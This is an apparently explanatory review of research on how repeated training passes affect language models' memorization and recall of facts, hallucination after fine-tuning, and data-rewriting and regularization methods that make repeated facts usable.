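Olmo's loss on held-out solutions rose with the number of passes. That would normally be a sign to stop, but accuracy on the training tokens was a better guide. The gains ended around when a model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions, and the two Qwen models then got worse. The smallest model reached that point first.

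Much of Olmo 3's improvement came from learning to finish its answers. It finished within the 30,000-token limit in 24% of attempts after one pass and in 89% after 32 passes. This explains how the single-pass model could score 11.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

The solutions also did not need to be correct. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on solutions with wrong final answers, and after 16 passes it scored 40.0% on one of the mathematics sets, compared with 37.3% after training on correct ones. If the model had mainly been learning facts from the solutions, the wrong ones should have lowered its score. The researchers suggest that repetition brought out abilities the models already had from pretraining, but they consider the cause an open question.

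Each worked solution demonstrates the same procedure of reasoning through a problem at length, stating an answer and stopping. A model trained repeatedly on 400 solutions still sees 400 different demonstrations of that procedure. Anya Briar Forger's birth city, by contrast, appears only in her biography, so the model can't learn it from repeated training on other people's biographies. The experiment shows that a model can overfit to its training text and still get better at a skill, but it doesn't show that the model can use the facts it has memorized.

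### What pretraining would need

In all of these experiments, the models practiced the kind of task they were later tested on, whether answering questions, combining facts or solving problems. Fine-tuning on questions, which often follows pretraining, resembles the question phase of Wu and colleagues' experiment. For it to make memorized facts usable, though, the pretraining documents would have to state those facts so that the name and the relation are enough to predict the answer. A table row that gives a person's name, the word "birthplace" and a city comes closer to this than a paragraph of biography does, but nobody has tested whether repeating such tables in pretraining makes the facts usable after fine-tuning.

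To learn to combine facts, a model would also need many more examples of combined facts than ordinary text seems to provide. In the Wikipedia-based questions, the ratio of such examples to individual facts was about one-seventh of the level that slow grokking is thought to need. A fact that never appears as the second step of a chain may never become usable in one, however long training lasts.

Another obstacle is the number of passes required. The model needed about six passes in quick succession to recall all the author facts, and grokking took more than 1,000, while builders commonly plan two to five. A builder could repeat a small subset more often, but this could make the model worse at predicting everything else.

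## Does repetition make a model's factual answers more reliable?

Seeing a fact more often usually makes a model more accurate about it, especially when the fact appears in different documents. Repetition helps less when a question is asked in an unexpected way, and it doesn't teach the model to say when it doesn't know. It can also make the model less accurate on facts it already knew. In one fine-tuning experiment, a model that made 50 passes over unfamiliar facts correctly answered 55.8% of questions on facts it had previously known well, compared with 95.6% when training stopped after five to ten passes.

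### Three parts of reliability

A reliable model answers correctly, gives the same answer however the question is worded, and doesn't invent an answer when it lacks the fact. Researchers call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question never invents a fact but gives no correct answers, and one that names New York as everyone's birthplace is consistent but usually wrong.

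Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured consistency in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by asking Google's PaLM 2-S each question ten times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time. The model's most probable answer was right every time for 24% of the questions and only some of the time for 23%. For another 17%, the right answer appeared only when the model chose its words partly at random, and for 36% it never appeared. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan. A test that asks each question once would score such a fact as known or unknown by chance.

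### The stages of learning a fact

Zucchet and colleagues tracked how models with 44 million parameters learned invented biographies. They generated every biography afresh from sentence patterns, so the training data repeated the same people but never the same text.

The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each university is. After this very short stage, they predicted the facts about as well as an ideal model that knew the statistics but nothing about any individual. Their progress then stopped for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models began to connect people with their details only after this plateau, and their accuracy climbed from near zero.

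During the plateau, a model builds the attention mechanism that picks out a person's name when the text is about to state a fact about them. Until that mechanism works, the correction from a wrong prediction spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at various points in training and imposed them on another model as it trained from scratch. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau.

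Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the finished model doesn't retain facts from text it saw before the plateau ended, though these early exposures may help build the recall mechanism. A researcher who stopped training during the plateau would find no benefit from repetition, even if the model was about to learn.

The researchers then made some people appear more often than others. This shortened the plateau, because the model could build the mechanism on a few familiar people, but it learned facts about everyone else more slowly. Too much imbalance lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people. The best compromise was to train on a small group first and then on everyone equally. The benefit of repeating some people more often resembles that of including "celebrities" in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments.

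### Rare facts and the number of documents

Real corpora repeat some facts far more often than others. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

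People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with and without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, making one pass in each case. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but changed it little on questions that had few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway. This is better evidence that frequency affects accuracy than the correlations in other studies.

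*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicted whether OLMo could recall it at checkpoints from early in pretraining onward.

Document counts exaggerate how often a model sees a fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the matching documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question they were matched to. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) varied the number of exposures directly and found that accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. If a fact appears on one page, five passes over that page give the model five exposures, which is near the bottom of that curve.

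### Can one document stand in for many?

Kandpal and colleagues counted separate documents, which usually differ in wording, rather than repeated passes over one text. The closest comparison of the two comes from *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a project that trains models to produce the address of the right web page for a search query. After 16 exposures to each training pair of query and page, a 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked the right page first for 67.4% of the queries it had trained on, compared with 64.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model after two exposures.

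The researchers then trained the model on 16 examples per page, using either two queries eight times each or 16 different queries once each. Training on the two repeated queries taught the model to answer them. Training on 16 different queries also helped it answer close variants of the training queries and, less often, queries unlike any of them. Repetition can therefore make a model accurate on familiar queries without making it consistent across new ones.

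In the late-pretraining experiments of Lee and colleagues, repeated documents raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts by 2.9 points, while blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same material raised it by 8 points. The repeated documents contained the exact answer phrases more often and raised the probability of those phrases more. Repetition therefore taught the wording better but did less to help the model choose the right fact.

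Heavy repetition can also fail on all of these measures. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, took 12,290 recent facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" section and trained models on each one 1,000 times. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with an answer counted as correct if it contained the right phrase.

| Type of question | Before training | After 1,000 repeats of each fact |
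|---|---|---|
| Direct question about a new fact | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Reworded question | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Question that needs another fact too | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Question about older knowledge | 58.5% | 45.3% |

The model had trained on plain statements and was then tested on questions without worked examples, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the failure. Flan-T5, a much smaller model that learned the same facts by filling in blanks, answered 46.1% of the direct questions but only 33.3% of the reworded ones. With only 1,000 facts, accuracy on most types of question kept rising until about 6,000 repeats, but knowledge of older facts declined by up to 10% after 3,000 repeats.

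### Facts that a model stores but can't reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't produce. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage before the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to finish the statement or answer a question about the fact. To check whether it could produce the fact without the passage, they asked four questions. Two followed the order of the original statement and two reversed it, with different wordings in each direction.

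Each model answered every question eight times. If $c$ answers were right and $i$ were wrong, the question's score was

$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if $g$ was above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tests. They counted it as known only if $g$ was above 0.5 on all four questions, so their definition of knowledge requires consistency as well as accuracy.

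The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without writing out any reasoning first. Smaller models more often lacked the facts. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. As the models grew, more of their errors came from facts that they had stored but failed to recall.

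Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The two recall rows include only facts the model had stored.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-visited pages | Most-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | about 83% | about 96% |

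In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored, so it mostly helped the models retrieve facts rather than work them out. Their answers also became more consistent across the eight attempts, so the improvement is unlikely to have come only from more varied answers.

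Rewording a question did not significantly change any model's recall, but reversing it usually did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74.0% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but can't always use it. However, a model could also choose the right option because it associates the names in the question with that answer, without having learned how they are related.

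The storage test has a similar weakness, because a 100-word passage offers many cues. In the biography experiments, models used such cues to complete facts that they could not retrieve from a name. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess, but a correct completion still shows only that the model can produce the fact in a context similar to the original.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many passes these models made over Wikipedia. The results suggest that their training was enough to store most rare facts but not to make them easy to recall. Facts about popular subjects might be easier to recall because many other pages cover those subjects, but page visits are only a rough guide to how often a subject appears in the training data.

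### Why models invent answers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their models on people who had never appeared in training. The models began to give confident false details about these people at the same time as they learned true ones about the people they had seen. They were less confident on average about the unseen people, so confidence partly distinguished the two groups, but they did not return to predicting from the general statistics they had learned earlier.

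Rare subjects cause similar trouble. Models respond to concepts that don't exist much as they respond to rare real ones, according to *PhantomBench* (2026).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that invention follows from what pretraining rewards. They turn a model into a judge of true and false statements by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then test it on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. If $e$ is the share of statements that it misjudges, the share of false statements in the text it generates is at least

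$$2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after ordinary pretraining. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate many false ones.

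Some facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model straight from pretraining will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, found no such statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once.

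A second pass over the corpus doesn't remove this limit, even though every birthday then appears at least twice. The number of birthdays that appear only once in a corpus indicates how many others it probably lacks. Repeating the corpus changes this count but adds none of the missing birthdays. A model that overfitted until it could only recite its training text would avoid false statements if the text were true, but it would be a poor language model.

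Later training doesn't necessarily stop a model from guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or "I don't know," so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Developers who train models to do well on such tests encourage guessing.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether new facts make this worse. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of questions that differed in how well the model already knew the answers. Some runs stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes. Others continued for 50 passes, until the model had learned every training answer.

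| Fine-tuning questions | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 passes | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Never answered correctly before | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Extra passes over familiar facts did almost no harm, so the number of passes alone doesn't explain the damage. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. If $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of familiar and unfamiliar examples learned, each divided by the size of the training set, test accuracy in percent was approximately

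$$36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

If half of a training set is unfamiliar, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. Removing the unfamiliar examples barely changed accuracy at the early stop but prevented most of the later decline.

Early stopping protected the model's old knowledge by ending training before the model had learned most of the unfamiliar facts. The experiment used a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on known facts held out of fine-tuning peaked at 93% within two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned new facts, and stopped falling once they had learned them all. When training contained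 only familiar facts, accuracy stayed level.

### How new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena," while others had random codes. After the models had learned a million new facts perfectly, their accuracy on facts they already knew fell by 39 points when the new names resembled real ones and by at most 4 when they were codes. A shortage of storage space would have caused similar damage with both kinds of name, so the researchers attribute the loss to interference between similar names.

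They describe this with a simplified memory in which every name has a numerical key. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to how similar the two keys are. The chance of losing an old fact falls as

$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}$$

rises. Here $m$ is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival, $\eta$ the size of the training steps, $S$ the total squared similarity between the old key and all the new ones, and $d$ the number of dimensions in a key. If repetition in pretraining increases $m$, well-rehearsed facts should survive later training better. The experiment doesn't test this, because Kaplan and colleagues did not vary how often the old facts had appeared.

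The remedy was to penalize the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. With this penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a setting closer to the biography experiments, fine-tuning models on four kinds of facts about invented people. When they replaced all the familiar facts of one kind with new ones, accuracy on questions of that kind fell by more than half, and accuracy on unrelated questions about real facts also declined. Accuracy fell much less when some familiar examples of the same kind remained, and adding a few familiar facts late in training reversed much of the loss.

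The studies disagree about what goes wrong inside a model when it learns new facts. Dang and colleagues found that models then paid less attention to the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable when their small models trained on new people, and they traced the damage to the feed-forward layers, which store the associations. Their models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the models recover but did not prevent the collapse.

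What text is repeated also matters when a model learns a series of new facts. O'Neill and colleagues found that the model retains earlier facts better if later training uses varied examples.

### Training a model to admit ignorance

Gekhman and colleagues also took the fine-tuning set that was half unfamiliar and replaced the answers to the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know." At the early stop, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. The model trained on the relabelled set answered only 58.7% of the questions, and 61.8% of those answers were correct. Over the whole test, it therefore got about 36% right and 22% wrong.

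After 50 passes, a model trained to admit ignorance on unfamiliar questions was still 61.8% accurate on the questions it answered, while the ordinary model's accuracy had dropped to 38.8%. Repetition did the first model little harm, although it became slightly more reluctant to answer.

Training can make a model's factual answers less reliable when it reinforces the model's own mistakes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) studied models given the kind of training that developers use to improve reasoning. The models became more likely to repeat false answers that the training had reinforced, and recall of those answers rose by 4.83% on average. This happened even when a model had corrected itself later in the same response. The models also became less likely to decline to answer those questions.

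## Which changes to data or training make repetition yield usable facts?

Rewriting documents so that a model sees the same facts in many forms has the best record of making those facts usable. After equal amounts of training, an 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 16% of questions about a set of Wikipedia articles when trained on repeats of the originals, 26% when trained on paraphrases, and 63% when trained on more varied material generated from the articles. Changes to the training procedure, such as stronger regularization or better-timed repeats, let a model make more passes before its predictions get worse. Their developers tested them mainly on held-out loss, general benchmarks or mathematics, so we don't know whether they help models use facts.

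### Ten passes or ten rewritings

A simple program can reword and shuffle template biographies, but rewording real documents takes a language model. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares this kind of rewriting with plain repetition. The developers continued training an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

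| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewriting of each article | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewritings of each article | 1 | 28.94% |

Every run trained the model on each article ten times, so the runs used similar numbers of training tokens if the rewrites were about as long as the originals.

Training on ten different rewritings of the articles gave a score 5.2 points higher than ten passes over the originals, but only 1.6 points of that gain came from the additional wordings. Ten passes over a single rewriting already gave a score 3.6 points higher. The single rewriting may have helped because it stated the facts more plainly than the articles do, or because the model had already trained on the original wording and the rewriting gave it a second one. The comparison includes no score from before the extra training, so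 it doesn't show how much ten passes over the originals helped.

The developers saw similar gains on other large collections of factual text. They rewrote each collection at most twice.

### More than paraphrases

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tested whether other kinds of rewriting work better than paraphrasing. In their method, Active Reading, a model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a fact to other knowledge or quizzing itself. It then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the resulting texts become training data.

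The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for 20,000 steps on each kind of text, with 10% ordinary web text mixed in. Each rewriting method produced about four billion words. One test used 3,449 SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the other used questions about companies' financial filings.

| Training | Wikipedia questions | Finance, finding information | Finance, all questions |
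|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

Llama had almost certainly trained on the Wikipedia articles several times before this experiment, yet it answered only 7.4% of the questions about them correctly. Further training on repeated copies of the articles doubled its score. Active Reading raised the score almost to the level the same model reached when given the article with each question. That gap stayed wide on the full set of finance questions, which includes numerical and logical reasoning, so Active Reading helped the model state facts more than it helped it reason with them.

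The Active Reading scores in the table come from prompts that didn't mention the test, so a hint about the test does not explain the gains. When the prompts described the test, accuracy was three points higher on the Wikipedia questions and about five points lower on finding information in the filings.

Adding more paraphrases stopped helping early, probably because a document can be restated in only so many ways. The gains from generated questions levelled off later, and those from Active Reading were still growing at four billion words. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that new explanations of the material helped more than paraphrases did.

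Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, that each further round of rephrasing helped less. They wanted to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 the contents of 265 articles and short books, which came to only 1.3 million tokens. They first adapted a rephrasing method that Maini and colleagues had used in 2024 to make pretraining more efficient.

Yang and colleagues' alternative, EntiGraph, has a model list the people, places and concepts in a document and then write about how two or three of them are related in it. A document with 30 such items has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples, so the method can produce many different texts from one document. They generated 455 million tokens this way, about 350 for every original token.

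The model answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents without seeing them. Each doubling of the generated text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Training on all of the generated text raised accuracy 80% as much as supplying the documents with the questions. With the documents in the prompt, the trained model also did better than the original model.

The most elaborate method doesn't always work best, though. Lin and colleagues left EntiGraph out of their comparison because it had scored lower than generated questions and answers in Yang and colleagues' own tests. Generated questions resemble the test format, which may give them an advantage they wouldn't have in other uses.

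### What rewriting costs

The first drawback is the computing power required. To cover all of Wikipedia, Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens from six million articles, about 167,000 per article. That is roughly a fifteenth of the 15.5 trillion tokens in Kimi K2's whole pretraining run. With this data, their 8-billion-parameter model beat models with 236 billion and 405 billion parameters on factual questions. The extra computing can make sense when a smaller model will answer many questions afterwards.

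A language model may also add false details when it rewrites a document, so Yang and colleagues keep the source in the prompt while it writes. Moonshot's developers also compare the meaning of each rewritten passage with the original as a first quality check, but this could miss a wrong digit in a birth date because the two passages would mean almost the same thing. Repetition makes such an error worse, because a model that makes ten passes over one faulty rewriting trains on the wrong date ten times. If it trained on ten different rewritings instead, nine correct ones would outweigh a single faulty one.

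Generated text can also lose detail. Language models tend to shorten long texts when they rewrite them, so Moonshot's developers split each document into pieces, rewrite the pieces in order with the earlier context in view, and join the results. With EntiGraph, if the model doesn't list an item in the first step, the generated texts may never mention the facts about it. Keeping some of the original text in the training data would limit both problems.

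### Stronger regularization and ensembles

Active forgetting, which resets part of a model between rounds of training on the same text, modestly improved answers to two-step questions. Most other changes to the training procedure alter the loss function.

Regularization discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with limited text but unlimited computing power. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the held-out loss. Much stronger weight decay fixed this, and the best setting for the largest models was 32 times the usual one.

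With that change, larger models kept improving. The best number of epochs was 16 for models of up to 300 million parameters and eight for the larger ones. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had one unique token for every seven parameters. In Chai and Xiong's experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model had more data per parameter, with one token for every two, but was already getting worse after about 3.6 epochs. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a safe number of passes depends heavily on how the model is trained.

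Kim and colleagues also used ensembles, which average the next-token scores of several models trained separately on the same text, each in a different order and from different starting weights. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models reached a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. Ensembles did best when each member made about twice as many passes with half the weight decay, which made each one overfit more. A likely explanation is that the members pick up different patterns from the same text, and averaging keeps what they have in common.

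An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model. To avoid this, the researchers had the ensemble generate text and trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The gains carried over to general benchmarks. The best ensemble scored 9% higher on average than the best unregularized model on three sets of everyday-reasoning and science questions. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on four billion tokens of mathematical text, and its average score on three mathematics tests rose in steps:

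| Training on mathematical text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
| Same text, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| Same text, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

Extra epochs contributed only 1.3 points of the gain, less than smaller batches or ensembling. Stronger weight decay didn't help here. None of these tests requires a fact that the model could have learned only from the repeated text. Weight decay could even make such facts harder to retain, because it removes whatever the training text doesn't keep reinforcing, and a detail from a single page gets little reinforcement.

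### Repeating text once it has faded

Zuo and colleagues propose to choose the moment of each repeat by measuring how much the model still remembers. They compare the model's loss on a document at first encounter with its loss after $\tau$ more tokens of other text:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{after }\tau}.$$

The retention window is the longest interval for which this gap stays above a chosen threshold. The generalization window is the length of training after which scores on new tasks start to fall. The memorization window is the shorter of the two. Under the proposed rule, an epoch should last at least as long as the memorization window, and training should stop before the scores fall. To control the interval, the documents appear in the same order in every epoch, so each one returns after exactly one epoch. Ordinary shuffling across epochs could bring a document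 back almost at once or not for a very long time.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on 800 million tokens of worked mathematics problems and lengthened the epoch by mixing in ordinary web text. Accuracy on competition problems peaked after about 30 passes with an epoch of 0.85 billion tokens, about 125 passes with 0.95 billion, and about 175 with 1.6 billion. Doubling the epoch to 3.2 billion tokens made little further difference.

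Longer epochs also contained more web text, so spacing may not be the only reason accuracy improved. The run with an epoch of 0.85 billion tokens did far better than a run on mathematics alone, although its documents repeated only 6% later. Accuracy was highest with an epoch of 0.95 billion tokens, slightly below the retention window of one to five billion that Zuo and colleagues measured. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of spacing from that of the data mixture, and they have not yet built a scheduler that adjusts repeats during training.

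Their rule may even space repeats too far apart for learning facts. Waiting until the model has forgotten a document may be best for the loss, but the model then has to start learning the document's facts again, a problem Chang and colleagues raised about widely spaced repeats. Testing the same model on both loss and questions about facts in the repeated text would settle this.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

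The goldfish loss attacks verbatim recall directly. Training skips a fixed share of the tokens when it computes the loss, so the model reads them but never practices predicting them. If $K$ is the set of tokens that remain, the loss is

$$\ell_K(x) = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j \in K}\log p(x_j \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{j-1}).$$

Whether training skips a token depends on the words just before it, so every pass over the same passage skips the same tokens. If training chose the skipped tokens afresh on each pass, the model would learn every token in the passage after a few passes.

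If training skips one token in four, the model must guess about 12 tokens of a 50-token passage from general knowledge of the language. If it gives each of those tokens a probability of one half and all the others a probability of one, its chance of reproducing the passage exactly is about one in 4,000, no matter how many times it has trained on the passage.

Hans and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 to stop models from reciting their training data, and they tested it on recitation and general benchmarks. There is little reason to expect it to make facts easier to extract, because the remaining tokens still follow the same surface cues on every pass. It could also hide a fact completely. If "Princeton" is among the skipped tokens in Anya Briar Forger's biography, no number of passes over that text will train the model to produce it.

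Rewriting would fix this, since different words before the city would change which tokens are skipped. With one token in four skipped, the chance that "Princeton" is skipped in all five independent wordings is about 0.1%.

### Specialist data from the start of pretraining

Builders usually keep a small specialist dataset for fine-tuning. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a study from the data-curation company DatologyAI, tested the alternative of repeating it throughout pretraining and then fine-tuning on it as well. They used a billion-parameter model, 200 billion tokens of pretraining and three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, symbolic music notation and mathematical proofs. If specialist text makes up a fraction $\delta$ of $T$ training tokens and the dataset has $|\mathcal{D}|$ tokens, the number of passes over it is

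$$E = \frac{T\delta}{|\mathcal{D}|}.$$

A 5% share therefore means about 33 passes, and a 2% share about 13. The specialist text replaced ordinary text, so all the pretraining runs had the same total length.

Early exposure lowered the final loss on new specialist text by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. Matching these small gains by ordinary pretraining would take 1.4 to 1.75 times as many tokens. The models did better on most multiple-choice tests in their fields, by up to six points in mathematics and four in music theory. They also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they had less left to learn.

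The researchers attribute the benefit to the ordinary text surrounding the repeated data. In fine-tuning, where every token came from the specialist dataset, the loss on new specialist text began to rise after about five passes. In pretraining, the ordinary text in each batch kept the model from overfitting the repeated data, even after tens of passes. Lin and colleagues saw something similar with Active Reading. Accuracy fell sharply when they added material from many more Wikipedia articles, but recovered when they increased both the size of each weight update and the amount of ordinary text, although the model trained for the same 5,000 steps on the articles in the test.

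The dataset has to be large enough. With only 3 million tokens, even a 0.1% share of 200 billion training tokens would mean about 67 passes, and the data helped less or even hurt as pretraining grew longer. For a 30-million-token dataset, adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better, at a 1% share, or about seven passes. The 3-million-token dataset overfitted even then. The best share also falls as training gets longer. A 10% share gave the lowest loss for runs of under 30 billion tokens but began to hurt after about 50 billion, or 17 passes.

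These experiments show that repeated text does less harm when it is diluted, and that a model can get better at a field this way. They don't show whether the model can answer questions about facts stated only in the repeated documents, since the multiple-choice tests cover general knowledge and skills in each field. The datasets kept their original wording, so each fact appeared in the same form on every pass.

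### Controlling how often a fact appears

A builder could also measure whether a model knows a fact and adjust how often that fact appears in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, did this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They had another model paraphrase each of four texts about invented subjects 10,000 times. Every 1,000 steps, a controller measured the trained model's probability for the right answers to 16 questions about the texts. If that probability was more than 5% below the target, the controller doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training. If it was more than 5% above, the controller halved the number. The target rose steadily from zero to 0.08. Because doubling caused sudden spikes, the researchers later limited how much the number could change at once.

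The model finished at 0.05, close to the target, and answered 25% of the questions correctly. The controller inserted about 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training text, so each text took about 0.003%. If every text needed that much, a training run could teach only about 33,000 of them, even if it contained nothing else. Real models learn from far more documents than that, so 0.003% is unlikely to be the minimum. Bordt and Pawelczyk suggest that machine-written paraphrases may be less informative than natural text.

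The experiment shows that a controller can steer a model's knowledge during pretraining, but not that it does better than inserting the same tokens at a constant rate. The experiment used only paraphrases, so it doesn't show how many identical copies would be needed. Another part of the same run trained the model on identical copies of benchmark questions with their correct answers. The model then scored about one point higher on questions that had appeared four times and 19 points higher on those that had appeared 144 times. These tests reused the wording from training, so the gain may be partly verbatim recall.

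### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it changes | Measured effect | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewritings of each article | Variety of wording | SimpleQA accuracy of 28.9%, against 23.8% for ten passes over the originals | Reversing or combining the facts |
| Active Reading | Variety of wording and of tasks | 63.3% of Wikipedia questions right, against 15.9% for repeated originals | Reversing the facts |
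| EntiGraph | Which facts appear together | 80% of the accuracy gain from having the documents at hand | Pretraining from scratch |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | How closely the model fits the text | Held-out loss of 3.32 for eight models, against 3.57 for one; better general benchmarks and mathematics | Questions about facts in the repeated text |
| Memorization-guided reuse | Time between repeats | Mathematics accuracy peaked after about 175 passes instead of 30 as epochs grew longer | Use of facts, larger models, and spacing apart from the text mixture |
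| Goldfish loss | Which tokens the model practices predicting | Less verbatim recall | Use of facts in the repeated text |
| Specialist data in pretraining | Timing and dilution of repeats | Loss on new specialist text 0.8% to 2.0% lower; up to six points more on multiple-choice tests | Questions about facts found only in the repeated documents |
| Controller for fact frequency | Number of paraphrases of each text | 25% of questions about invented subjects right | The same number of tokens at a constant rate, or as identical copies |
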